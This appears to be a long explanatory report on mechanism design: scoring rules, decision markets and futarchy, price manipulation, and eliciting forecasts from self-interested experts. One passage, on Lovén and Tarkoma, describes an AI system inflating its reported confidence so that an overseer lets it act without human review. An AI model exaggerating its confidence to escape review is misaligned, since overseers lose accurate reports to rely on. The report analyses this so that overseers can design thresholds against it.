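An agent earns more when the planner takes a predictable option, so she has a reason to steer the planner toward one. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this motive by paying each agent her own score minus the average score of the others. A predictable option then raises everyone's score, so nobody gains by steering the planner toward it.

Suppose two agents both know that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The planner uses the higher of the two forecasts for each option, then takes the better option. If one agent rates A at 0, the other's forecast of 0.6 still leads the planner to take A, and the liar ends up 0.72 behind. If both rate A at 0, the planner takes B and both earn nothing. This isn't an equilibrium, because either could gain 0.72 by telling the truth about A. Nor is it an equilibrium for both to rate B at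 0.9, because either could tell the truth without changing the choice and finish 1.28 ahead.

In every equilibrium, the planner takes the best option and both agents forecast its result honestly. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all results alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition does this. The planner therefore doesn't have to put a value on each result, as it would if it sold shares. Forecasts for rejected options are still unreliable. The planner can improve them by sometimes taking other options, and it only needs to take ones that would be acceptable if everyone knew the truth, so it doesn't have to risk a disastrous one.

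The theory assumes that the agents have the same information. It can fail when they don't, because an agent who knows more than the others about a bad option can gain by getting the planner to take it. Suppose both agents know that B succeeds with probability 0.45. Agent 1 has learned that A's probability is 0.3, while agent 2 knows only that it is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chances, and so forecasts 0.5. If the planner averages the forecasts and both agents are honest, A's average is 0.4, so the planner takes B and both agents earn nothing. If agent 1 raises her forecast for A to 0.41, the average becomes 0.455 and the planner takes A. She then expects to gain 0.056, because even her inflated forecast is closer to the truth than her rival's.

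Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight options for a simulated planner. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to push the planner towards predictable options, and the planner's payoff soon stopped improving. Competition prevented this and reversed it in networks that had already learned to do it. Competition still worked when the forecasts came from slightly different versions of one network, although that difference is small compared with the one in the example.

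Competition can also help a planner who doesn't know which results to ask about. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, describe a firm that can keep its old software or install an update. The firm values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| | Exceeds target (10) | Meets target (9) | Minor failure (5) | Major failure (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
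| Old software | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.60 |
| Update | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.45 |

A forecast that combines the two good results still favours the old software. If it also combines the two failures, it wrongly favours the update, because the firm can't tell that the update's failures are mostly major.

No payment can reliably make a single agent choose the right level of detail. The crudest forecast is sometimes enough, so it must then earn the most, but the agent could give that forecast every time and collect the same payment. With two agents, the second may split the first one's categories further, and if the split changes the planner's decision, the second wins a reward at the first one's expense. The first agent therefore offers the simplest set of categories for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues tried this with language models, which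 chose a few tests to help a weaker model judge computer code.

### How people respond to proper scores

These results assume that agents understand their incentives. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested this with 299 students. The computer picked one of two urns, and the students reported the probability that it had picked the red one. The screen displayed this probability, so they had nothing to work out. A forecast *p* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *p*² if it was not. As with the lotteries for risk-averse agents in the peer prediction section, anyone who prefers winning to losing should report honestly.

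When the students could see exactly how each forecast changed their chances, 41.5% of their reports were false, and only 15% of the students were truthful every time. False reports were off by 0.167 on average and tended to be too close to one half. They were more common when the true probability wasn't one half.

The payments help explain why. If the true probability is 0.8, an honest forecast wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is not. A forecast of 0.7 wins 91% and 51% of the time. A student may see a loss of 5 percentage points against a gain of 15 and overlook that the loss is four times as likely. Overall, forecasting 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

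Students were more truthful when the researchers told them that honesty gave the best chance of winning but didn't give them the numbers. When students learned the numbers gradually, through feedback after each round, false reports rose over the session until they were as common as among students who had seen the numbers from the start. A calculator that combined the two chances reduced false reports and removed the bias towards one half.

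The students in this experiment had no motive to lie and no decision to influence, so their results are weak support for describing the rule in words and keeping the formula in an appendix. An agent with a motive to lie may work out the formula herself. The experiment also gives little evidence about how often people would discover the steering strategy, because its gain of 0.30 in the earlier example is much easier to notice than 8 cents.

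### Risk and effort

Each lottery in that experiment paid a fixed prize or nothing, so risk aversion shouldn't have affected the students' forecasts. Risk aversion does matter when scores are paid in money. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project will succeed with probability 0.75. Under a quadratic rule, an honest forecast pays her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a forecast of 0.5 pays 75 either way. The honest forecast pays 81.25 on average, but a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would say 0.5 to get the certain 75. In Liu and Saona's model, that is an analyst who values a 50% chance of 100 at less than about 26.

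If the planner knows how risk-averse the agent is, the planner can pay her the sum of money whose utility to her equals a proper score. If the planner doesn't know, the rule must be proper at every level of risk aversion, and Liu and Saona show that such a rule can do little more than pay a higher amount when the result she called more likely occurs and a lower amount otherwise. The planner then learns only whether her belief is above or below one half. That is enough in the running example, where a good object gains as much as a bad one loses, but not for a lender whose threshold is 0.3. To get exact probabilities from agents with unknown attitudes to risk, the planner has to pay in lottery tickets, the method that confused the students Danz and colleagues studied.

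An honest forecast is also of little use if the agent hasn't examined the object. Suppose the agent in the running example is risk-neutral and has to pay to see her signal, and payments must lie between 0 and 1. A quadratic score of 1 minus the squared error raises her expected payment by only 0.039 if she looks. Earlier work that Liu and Saona build on shows that the strongest incentive comes from a cruder rule, under which she reports only whether the object seems better or worse than expected under the prior. Here it pays 1 if she says "worse" and the object is bad, 0.82 if she says "better" and it is good, and nothing otherwise. Looking now raises her expected payment by 0.18, more than four times as much. Liu and Saona find that the best rule for a risk-averse agent has the same two-answer form, with payments that depend only on the prior and on how risk-averse she is.

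The crude rule gives her no reason to reveal how strong her evidence is. In the running example that doesn't matter, because the planner knows the precision of her signal and can work out the strength from that. If her evidence could be of any strength, the planner would have to choose between encouraging her to look harder and encouraging her to reveal more of what she finds.

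## Letting a betting market guide the decision

A scoring rule pays the people the planner has chosen to ask, while a betting market is open to anyone who thinks the current forecast is wrong, and people who bet badly pay those who bet well. The planner opens a separate market for each option. If the planner takes the option, a contract bought at price *x* pays 1 after a success and nothing after a failure. If the planner takes a different option, the buyer gets *x* back. When trading ends, the planner takes the option with the highest price.

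The refund means that a buyer needs to think only about the cases in which the planner takes the option. Her average gain is

$$P(\text{taken})\times\big(P(\text{success}\mid\text{taken})-x\big),$$

so she buys as long as the price is below the chance of success given that the planner takes the option.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces this design, the decision market, to an article he published in 1999. He gave the name "futarchy" to a form of government in which people vote on goals and markets choose the policies. On a smaller scale, a company's board could compare bets on the share price if it fires the chief executive with bets on the price if it doesn't.

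The refund can also come from the contracts themselves. In Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets*, a trader splits a dollar into two contracts, one that pays $1 if the government moves its troops and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She bets by swapping the first for contracts that pay $1 if the troops move and war follows. If the troops stay, the second contract returns her dollar.

### News between the bet and the decision

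The planner wants to know how likely an option is to succeed if she takes it. The price is the chance of success in the cases where she ends up taking it. The two probabilities can differ when her choice depends on something the traders haven't learned yet.

Suppose she can take either the running example's object, which is good with probability 0.55, or a different one that is good with probability 0.6. After trading ends, she will look at her own signal about the first object, which is right 70% of the time, and take that object only if the signal is good. Bets on the first object count only if she takes it, so traders will pay 0.74 for a contract on it, which is the probability that it is good given a good signal. If she followed the prices without looking at her signal, she would take the first object, even though the other is more likely to be good.

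Hanson calls this decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a company whose board knows what the shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while speculators know only a range. The prices favour keeping the executive, even though dismissal would be the better choice given what the speculators know. Hanson built this example as a worst case, and concludes from a range of others that the problem is rare overall.

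In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight posed a case with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The planner flips the coin whose contract has the higher final price, and that contract pays 1 if the coin lands heads. In the version that somebody later ran, the organiser reveals which kind coin B is a day before the markets close.

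A trader who buys a contract on B at price *x* before the reveal can't lose money. If B turns out to always land heads, its price rises to 1, the planner flips B, and the trader gains 1 − *x*. If B turns out to always land tails, its price collapses, the planner flips A, and the trader gets her money back. She gains 0.59(1 − *x*) on average, so B's price before the reveal should rise towards 1, although A is more likely to land heads.

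Bolton Bailey ran this case on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. B's price reached about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user opened extra markets on the two coins in the hope of correcting the price, without success. Hanson's analysis allows for a probability α that the planner ends up flipping the wrong coin, which makes a contract on B worth

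$$\frac{0.59(1-\alpha)}{0.59(1-\alpha)+0.41\alpha}.$$

A price of 0.90 corresponds to an α of about 14%.

The early price was misleading, but the final decision wasn't affected. After the reveal, the prices favour the right coin, and a planner who waits for them gets heads 84% of the time. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the markets close immediately, and on a 2 the organiser reveals coin B. B's nature is thus equally likely to come out before the close or not at all. If B has the higher price before any reveal, the planner flips it after every early close and after 59% of reveals, so a contract is worth

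$$\frac{0.59}{0.5+0.5\times0.59}\approx0.74.$$

B's price is above A's 0.60, so if the market closes early, the planner flips B, the worse coin. Here that lowers her chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would still have the higher price if its chance of heads were as low as 0.43.

The Manifold market shows that traders notice the refund and bid accordingly, but it is a single market built to produce that effect. According to the newsletter, it needed exactly known odds, news due before the market closed, and a decision that depended only on the price. It can't show how often real decisions meet these conditions.

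A second Manifold experiment seemed to favour futarchy. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the site's traders, locking in a move before opening three markets for each round. The traders played the move with the highest price, and bets on it paid out if they won the whole match. Tumbles could also bet until twelve hours before each round ended. The traders won 4–3, but someone choosing at random would win half of such matches. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* is more explicit about how little a small test can show. Its author used what he calls very bad statistical practice to score two markets on the results of experiments he had run on himself. The update in the title corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

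### Can a different payout fix the price?

Dynomight argues that no payout can make traders bid their overall estimate of an option's chance of success if they get a refund whenever the final price is below some threshold. This holds however the payout depends on what a trader paid, the final price and the result. For example, two traders might both expect the price to clear the threshold half the time, and both think the option succeeds 80% of the time when it does. When the price falls short, one puts the chance of success at 40% and the other at 10%. Overall, the first believes the option succeeds 60% of the time and the second 45%. But they disagree only about cases where they would get a refund, so any such payout is worth the same to both of them and they bid the same amount. Chen and colleagues' proof about forecasts for options that the planner will never take rests on a similar comparison.

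However, a planner may not need the overall probability if the best option still gets the highest price, as a reply posted under Dynomight's essay argues it should. Suppose a coin probably lands heads 40% of the time, and the planner flips it only if its price ends above 0.50. A bid of 0.45 is safe, because the price will pass 0.50 only if somebody has found out that the coin is better than it looks. But a trader who pushes the price from 0.49 to 0.51 can't count on somebody else's knowledge, because her own trade would cause the flip. Like a pivotal voter, she has to ask whether the coin is worth flipping given that her action decides whether it is flipped.

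This works if the organiser decides immediately. When the closing day is random, a trader can push B's price past 0.60 and still expect a profit, because the organiser may expose a bad coin before the close.

Hanson accepts that both coin cases produce badly biased prices and that a planner shouldn't follow them. His reply is that the bias needs three things in order, a price, then news, then a decision, and that planners can usually avoid this order. He suggests several ways to do so:

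- **Let insiders trade.** If people who know what the planner knows can bet, the price already includes it. This is less promising when the secret is the planner's own motive. Dynomight imagines a board chair who may secretly want to ruin the chief executive. Dismissing him might help the company, but it would also be a sign of more damage to come, and the chair would have to reveal her plans by trading on them.
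- **Announce the time of the decision.** Traders then needn't worry about later news. Hanson would measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before it.
- **Add "wait" as an option.** When the closing day is random, the planner could run a market before each possible decision with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. Nothing can happen between a bet on "B now" and the flip, so its price is 0.59, against 0.60 for "A now". If the reveal is certain to come eventually, waiting is worth 0.84.
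- **Randomise some decisions.** The planner could roll two dice and, on a double one, let a coin toss decide. Bets that count only in those cases have unbiased prices.

Randomising is the most general remedy, but bets would count only once in 36 times, so traders would have little reason to tie up their money. Hanson also suggests a milder version, in which the planner randomly rejects 5% of the changes that the market favours. This achieves little if bets on rejection count after every rejection. When half of all proposals win approval, random rejections are only about 5% of all rejections, so the price mostly reflects the ordinary ones. Bets on rejection would have to count only after random rejections.

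### When the trading is the news

Hanson's reply is strongest when the new information comes from outside the market. But traders also learn from one another, so some critics of futarchy argue that the decision itself gives them new information, even if nobody announces anything.

Suppose a company will be worth 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and each trader has a faint clue about which is coming. Someone proposes a grand new headquarters that would lower the company's value by 5 either way. If traders expect such proposals to pass 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad times, a share is worth

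$$0.8\times100+0.2\times50-5=85$$

if the proposal passes and 60 if it fails. The harmful proposal has the higher price because its success suggests that times are good. A trader who knows that the headquarters is a waste can't profit from this, because the prices are correct for the cases in which her bets would count.

How well Hanson's reply holds up depends on how much of the traders' information is already in the prices. If the prices reflect every trader's clue by the close, the result of the vote reveals nothing new, and the two prices differ by exactly the 5 that the headquarters costs. If the clues are scattered and hard to infer from the prices, the remedies do less, because everyone is already an insider and the last trades can still reveal new information even when the closing time is announced. A planner also has the most to gain from using a market in this situation.

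Such a mistake could persist. If grand headquarters always win approval, a share is worth 70 given approval. Traders may go on believing that it would be worth only 60 given rejection, because no rejection ever happens to prove them wrong. A trader who correctly thinks it would be worth 75 can buy at 60, but she will only get her money back when the headquarters is approved. If she is rich enough to push the price given rejection above 70 herself, the company would reject the headquarters and avoid the mistake, and she would profit.

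### Contracts that pay more for unlikely choices

In the previous section, the planner divided a forecaster's score by the probability of the option taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) does the same with contracts. The planner gives every option some chance of being chosen and sells the contracts through an algorithm that raises the price as people buy. There are no refunds. If the planner takes an option that had probability φ, each winning contract pays 1/φ instead of 1.

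As with the scores, φ cancels out, so a contract on an option that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p*. This holds even if φ changes after news arrives, which solves the two-coin case. Suppose that after revealing coin B, the planner flips the higher-priced coin 90% of the time and the other 10%.

| Design | Worth of a contract on B before the reveal | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, higher price always wins | 1.00 | 84% |
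| Refunds, higher price wins 90% of the time | 0.93 | 79% |
| No refunds, winning contracts pay 1/φ | 0.59 | 79% |

Changing the payout makes the price accurate, while random choice alone barely moves it. Dynomight's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that traders always get a refund when the price ends too low.

Wang and Pfeiffer show that a trader expects the same profit as under the matching scoring rule, but the risks differ. A forecaster under a scoring rule may owe the planner a large sum. A trader can lose only what she paid for her contracts, but she can lose all of it because the planner happened to pick another option. The planner carries the remaining risk. The guarantee of honesty holds only for risk-neutral traders who consider each trade on its own.

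### Traders with a stake in the result

Refunds can make manipulation cheap. A trader who wants an option to lose can sell contracts on it until its price falls, and if the planner then rejects the option, the trader's bets are cancelled. Random settlement can make manipulation even cheaper. Suppose bets count only in the 1% of cases when a coin toss picks between two contractors. One contractor bids up its own price and wins the job in the other 99%. Its false bets cost it money only when the toss picks it, which happens once in 200 times, so it would risk a loss of up to 198 times what the job is worth to it. With payouts scaled by 1/φ and no refunds, each contract costs the manipulator, on average, the full amount by which it is overpriced.

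Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested refunds in online experiments. People manipulated prices only when they traded alone, could move the price far enough, and knew or could infer that the decision would follow the price. They stopped when a second trader made manipulation risky. This is encouraging, but the markets were simple ones where an honest trader could easily recognise a false price.

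Random bets on real markets have had longer-lasting effects. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders or when another site offered a forecast of the same event. A follow-up with a currency that people could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. None of these markets guided a decision, so the experiment measures how well traders correct a false price, not how hard someone with a stake in a decision would try to move it.

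Decision markets with real money exist mainly in cryptocurrency. Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* describes a platform that began in November 2023. Traders on it bet on an organisation's token in two markets, a "pass" market for a proposal passing and a "fail" market for it failing. The proposal passes if the token's average price over the trading period is higher in the "pass" market.

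On July 31, 2026, somebody proposed that Umbra, a project on this platform, send its whole $1.57 million treasury to the proposer's wallet. According to Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No*, the attacker bought in the "pass" market, then sold $103,600 worth in the "fail" market to push its price down. Other traders bought the cheap "fail" tokens and sold the overpriced "pass" ones. The attacker spent about $135,000 and the proposal failed, with the "pass" price 17% below the "fail" price. A month earlier, an attacker had taken an estimated $20 million from another organisation, BonkDAO, by buying about $4.4 million of tokens and winning an ordinary token vote in which hardly anyone took part.

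A proposal to steal a whole treasury is easy to recognise and very profitable to bet against. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) considers smaller thefts. Suppose a proposer asks for $1 million for useless consulting, which lowers the token's fair value from $1.00 to $0.98. The proposal needs a token price of $1.02 to pass, so she loses $0.04 on each token she buys to hold the price there. She breaks even if others sell her 25 million tokens. If they sell her only 10 million, she loses $400,000 on the tokens and receives $1 million. Many holders won't sell, because they would rather keep a token that has lost a little value than have cash.

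A proposer can also create selection bias on purpose. She might ask for $600,000 for a campaign that is worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joins and $100,000 if it doesn't. If the exchange has a 20% chance of joining, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if the news about the exchange is due during trading, traders expect the proposal to pass mainly when the exchange has joined, and their early bids may be high enough to make it pass. The effect partly limits itself, because the more often the proposal passes without the exchange, the less traders will pay.

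The article concludes that organisations need trusted reviewers to reject such proposals, which brings back the central authority that futarchy was meant to replace. One respondent argues that traders would punish small thefts more than these figures suggest, because approving one would be a sign of more to come. The respondent would mark a token down by 5–10% for a theft of 1–2%. Umbra's case doesn't settle whether other traders think the same way.

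The suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody attempts it. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who used market prices to choose a policy relied too little on the information in those prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone made them distrust accurate prices and choose worse policies.

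## When the people reporting gain from the decision

A trader who wants to sway a decision market has to bet against people who don't care about the decision, but an adviser often has no such opponents. For example, a division head who forecasts demand for her own product will run a bigger division if the firm launches it, and she may be the only person who knows the market. Ignoring her would waste what she knows, so the firm has to allow for her stake in the launch in some other way.

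Suppose the firm breaks even on a launch if the product has a 0.6 chance of selling well. It asks the division head for that chance and launches if she says 0.6 or more. Suppose also that the firm learns the demand even if it doesn't launch, which sets aside the missing results of the last two sections. It pays her a quadratic score, 1 minus the squared error of her forecast. If she believes *p* and says *r*, her expected score is (*r* − *p*)² lower than if she had said *p*. A launch is worth 0.04 to her, in the same units as the score.

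If she believes the chance is 0.5, she loses 0.01 by saying 0.6 but gets the launch. She does the same for any belief above 0.4, so the firm launches products that it would turn down if it knew what she thinks.

### Deducting what the decision is worth to her

The direct remedy is to take the 0.04 back. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Craig Boutilier pays the expert

$$S(r,x)-b(d(r),x),$$

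where *S* is a strictly proper score, *x* is the result, *d*(*r*) is the decision that follows from her forecast, and *b* is what that decision is worth to her if the result is *x*. She also gets *b* from the decision itself, so the two cancel. That leaves her with *S*, and honesty earns her the most.

In the example, the firm deducts 0.04 whenever it launches. Suppose instead that she would gain 0.10 from a successful launch and lose 0.05 from a failed one. The firm would then deduct 0.10 after a success and add 0.05 after a failure.

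Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty best for such an expert has this form, so the firm must know her stake. It doesn't have to announce its threshold if it promises to deduct the value to her of whatever it decides, and she can check the decision afterwards. Secrecy without the deduction would weaken her reason to lie but not remove it.

The deduction may lead her to say nothing. If she expects the firm to launch without her forecast, she can keep the whole 0.04 by staying silent. To ensure she takes part whatever she expects, the firm must leave her at least as well off as her favourite decision would. The cheapest way is to pay her 0.04 when it doesn't launch and nothing when it does. This removes her stake in the decision but gives her no reason to be accurate, so the firm must add a small payment that rewards accuracy. Boutilier concludes that such experts are worth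 consulting when their stakes are small compared with the planner's or their interests mostly match the planner's.

### Stakes that the planner can't see

The firm will usually have only a rough idea of the expert's stake. Boutilier shows that if the firm can place every stake within a range of width δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit is δ if the firm always deducts the same point in the range, such as the midpoint.

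A small gain can make a large lie worthwhile, because the expected penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size. If a launch is really worth 0.05 to the division head and the firm deducts 0.04, the remaining 0.01 is enough for her to overstate her belief by up to 0.1. She then gets a launch whenever her belief is above 0.5. Quadrupling the score would halve the amount she could gain from overstating by, to 0.05. Boutilier also suggests a score that penalizes errors more heavily near the planner's thresholds, since a lie does no harm unless it changes the decision.

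Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023, since revised), study planners who don't know the stakes and have a limited budget. In their main example, a city will spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus up to $100 million more in proportion to the average probability that twenty experts give to a severe flood. It has $5 million to pay the experts. Each receives

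$$\tfrac{1}{12}\left(1+r\,o-\tfrac{r^2}{2}\right)$$

million dollars, where *r* is her report and *o* is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if not. An expert who reports 0.9 gets about $125,000 after a flood and $50,000 otherwise.

Now suppose one expert has ties to a construction company and gains 0.1% of whatever the city spends. Overstating by 0.01 raises spending by $50,000, which is worth $50 to her and costs her about $4 in expected payment. She gains most by overstating by 0.06, which adds $300,000 to the city's spending. If all twenty experts had the same interest, they would add $6 million.

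A larger budget makes experts lie less but never makes them fully honest. The gain from a small lie is proportional to its size and the loss is proportional to its square, so a small enough lie always benefits the expert. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no mechanism with a finite budget removes this incentive to lie, unless the decision ignores the reports. For decisions that change smoothly with the reports, the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to the experts' total stakes divided by the budget. It also grows with how sharply the decision responds to the reports.

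The problem is worse when the decision has a sharp threshold. If the planner's ideal decision jumps at a threshold, then for some beliefs every mechanism misses the ideal by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however small the stakes and however large the budget. This is because an expert whose belief is close to the threshold can cross it with a lie that loses them almost nothing.

Wüthrich and colleagues suggest consulting more experts, because each one then has less influence. In the flood example, a single expert with a stake among forty would add $150,000 instead of $300,000. But this works only if the new experts have smaller stakes than the existing ones. If all forty had the same 0.1% stake, they would again add $6 million.

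Their mechanism concentrates the budget where reports affect the decision most, much as Boutilier suggests. If a city consults one expert and its spending varies with her report only between 0.4 and 0.6, the payment rule makes her incentive to correct an error six times as strong inside that range as outside it. For a family of similar decisions, the remaining manipulation is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. In simulations based on a lending study in Uganda, the mechanism raised a lender's profit.

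The planner can do better if an expert's interest in the decision comes from a bribe. Suppose a construction company keeps 5% of the city's spending as profit and promises one of the twenty experts a fraction *C* of that spending. She overstates by 60*C*, which raises spending by $300*C* million and the company's profit by $15*C* million. But the company owes her *C* times the city's total spending, which is at least $30*C* million. The bribe costs at least twice what it brings in, so the company doesn't offer it.

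Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that the city can be sure of preventing bribes with a budget of $100 million if it uses one expert, $5 million if it uses twenty, or $1 million if it uses a hundred. This holds if the briber pays a share of the whole amount. Bribery would be much cheaper if the briber could pay only for the increase.

### Accepting the lie and raising the bar

Some agents can't pay a deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, have in mind an AI system that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. Its training rewards accuracy, and an overseer lets it act without human review if its reported confidence is above a threshold. The overseer can't charge the system for approval but can choose the threshold.

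The same idea works for the division head. The firm leaves her score alone and launches only if she says 0.8 or more:

| Her belief | Cost of saying 0.8 | Value of a launch | What she says | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.6 or 0.8 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.9 | Yes |

The firm launches the same products it would launch if it could see her beliefs. At a belief of 0.6, both she and the firm are indifferent. She exaggerates when her belief is between 0.6 and 0.8, but this does the firm no harm because the firm has allowed for it.

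To find the bar, the planner asks which report would cost someone at the break-even belief exactly as much as approval is worth. With the quadratic score, the answer is

$$0.6+\sqrt{0.04}=0.8.$$

Lovén and Tarkoma show that the method works for every strictly proper score. With a logarithmic score and the same numbers, the bar is about 0.73. The bar depends only on the score, the break-even point and the value of approval, so the planner doesn't need to know how common good products are. A seller who sets a minimum price in an auction does need to know how bidders' values are distributed.

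An approval rule that leaves reports undistorted, or distorts them all equally, sorts products poorly. Suppose the firm launches with a probability equal to the report. With the quadratic score, everyone overstates by 0.02, and readers can subtract that amount. But the firm then launches 52% of the products that a forecaster privately rates at 0.5 and only 72% of those she rates at 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never a straight line when a suitable bar exists, so a planner who sorts products well must also distort the reports unequally.

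The bar can be gradual. In the example, the chance of a launch can rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, and the sorting is still perfect. If the chance rises more gently than that, some people with beliefs just above 0.6 stop short of 0.8 and get a launch only some of the time. When the shortfall in steepness is small, the loss is roughly proportional to its cube, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss about eightfold.

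No bar works if approval is worth too much. If the division head believes 0.6 but says 1, her expected score falls by (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If a launch is worth more than that to her, she would claim to be certain rather than lose it. If a launch is worth 0.25, for example, she would say 1 for any belief above 0.5, even if the firm launched only when she said 1.

The firm can restore the right cut-off by launching only 64% of the time when she says 1. The chance of a launch is then worth 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16 to her, which equals her expected loss from lying at the break-even belief. But the firm then turns down 36% of the products it should launch. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that rejects nearly all the bad products does better, but they don't know whether a rule that accepts some bad ones would. With a logarithmic score the problem never arises, because someone who claims certainty and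 turns out to be wrong suffers an unlimited loss.

Like the deduction, the raised bar requires the firm to know the stake, but mistakes about the stake do less harm. The table shows the lowest belief that leads to a launch when the firm wrongly thinks the stake is 0.04.

| True stake | Deduct 0.04, bar at 0.6 | No deduction, bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
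| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

After the deduction, she starts from an honest report, where a small lie loses her almost nothing, so a small remaining stake shifts her report a lot. With the raised bar, the person at the margin is already telling a large lie, and exaggerating further would lose her much more. The limit that Wüthrich and colleagues found for thresholds applies to both methods, because a planner who doesn't know the stake will sometimes get the cut-off wrong.

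Lovén and Tarkoma find that the best truthful mechanism makes no better decisions than the raised bar, and it must charge the agent exactly what approval is worth to her, as Boutilier's does. Its advantage is that the reports are honest, which matters if anyone else uses them. A hospital could safely raise the bar for a triage score that only decides admission, but a clinician who reads a score of 0.8 as a probability will be misled. Nobody can correct the score afterwards, because agents whose beliefs lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 all report the same number.

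### When values are private too

In many decisions, part of the planner's task is to find out what the agents want. Suppose two managers, A and B, will share a warehouse. The right size for the company depends on future demand, which nobody knows. Each manager has some evidence about demand. Each may also have a private bias, which is the amount by which she wants the warehouse to exceed the right size. Her loss is the square of the gap between the actual size and the one she wants.

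The efficient size minimizes the managers' total loss given everything they know. It equals the best estimate of the right size plus the average of the two biases. If the estimate is 10, A's bias is 2 and B has none, the efficient size is 11, but A would prefer 12. She can push the size up by overstating either her bias or her evidence, because the planner sees only the reports.

Ordinary mechanisms set payments using reports alone. Here is why they fail, supposing that B is honest, that A's bias can be anything from 0 to 2, and that her evidence can move the joint estimate anywhere from 10 to 11:

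- To stop her overstating her bias, the planner has to charge her a quarter of its square. A report of 2 therefore costs 1 more than a report of 0, whatever her evidence.
- To stop her overstating her evidence, the planner has to charge her an amount equal to her bias for each unit by which the evidence raises the estimate. The charge is 2 if her bias is 2, and nothing if she is unbiased, because she then has no reason to push the size up.

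The planner must charge more for a report of a bias of 2 and an estimate of 11 than for a report of no bias and an estimate of 10, but the required difference depends on the order in which the planner calculates it. If the planner changes the bias first, the difference is 1 + 2 = 3. If the planner changes the evidence first, it is 0 + 1 = 1. No charge can satisfy both conditions, so A will have a reason to lie somewhere.

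Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved a similar impossibility result in 2001 for agents whose private information has several dimensions and is independent across agents. The warehouse example follows Bergemann and colleagues' proof for the case mentioned at the start of the report, in which no payments based on reports alone lead to the efficient decision in posterior equilibrium. Their result holds even when each agent's evidence is a single number and is correlated with the other agents' evidence.

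The conflict weakens if no single agent's evidence matters much. If A's evidence couldn't move the joint estimate, the second condition would disappear. *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) presents a two-stage mechanism for agents who are informationally small in this way. As Bergemann and colleagues describe it, the agents first report their evidence, and the planner announces what it implies about the state. The agents then report what each option is worth to them, and the planner charges each agent for the loss she causes the others. In the warehouse example, the planner would announce an estimate of 10 before asking about biases. Side bets on other agents' reports can also help when signals are correlated, but they make honesty best only on average.

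### Asking again after the result

Another solution is to delay the payments. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, points out that the impossibility results assume agents never observe how the decision worked out for them. In his mechanism, the agents first report their private information, and the planner makes the decision that would be efficient if the reports were true. Once the agents have seen their own payoffs, they report those too, and the planner pays each agent the sum of the payoffs the others report. The planner can add to an agent's payment any amount that doesn't depend on that agent's own reports.

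This makes each agent care about everyone's payoff as much as her own. In the warehouse example, A pays whatever loss B reports. Ignore the loss from not knowing demand, which is the same whatever A says. If A is honest, the size is 11 and each manager expects a loss of 1, so A bears a total of 2. If she inflates her evidence to get a size of 12, her own expected loss falls to zero, but B's rises to 4 and A has to pay it. She does best to tell the truth about both her bias and her evidence, and the planner never has to separate the two.

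The second report is the weak point. B's statement of his loss affects only what A pays, so he has no reason either to lie or to be honest. A grudge against A, or a small bribe from her, would be enough to change his answer. The earlier mechanisms could outweigh a small temptation by strengthening the incentive to be honest, but here B has no such incentive. Bergemann and colleagues also note that an agent may have only a vague, subjective sense of how the decision affected her, that nobody may be able to verify her report, and that the planner may have no chance to ask again.

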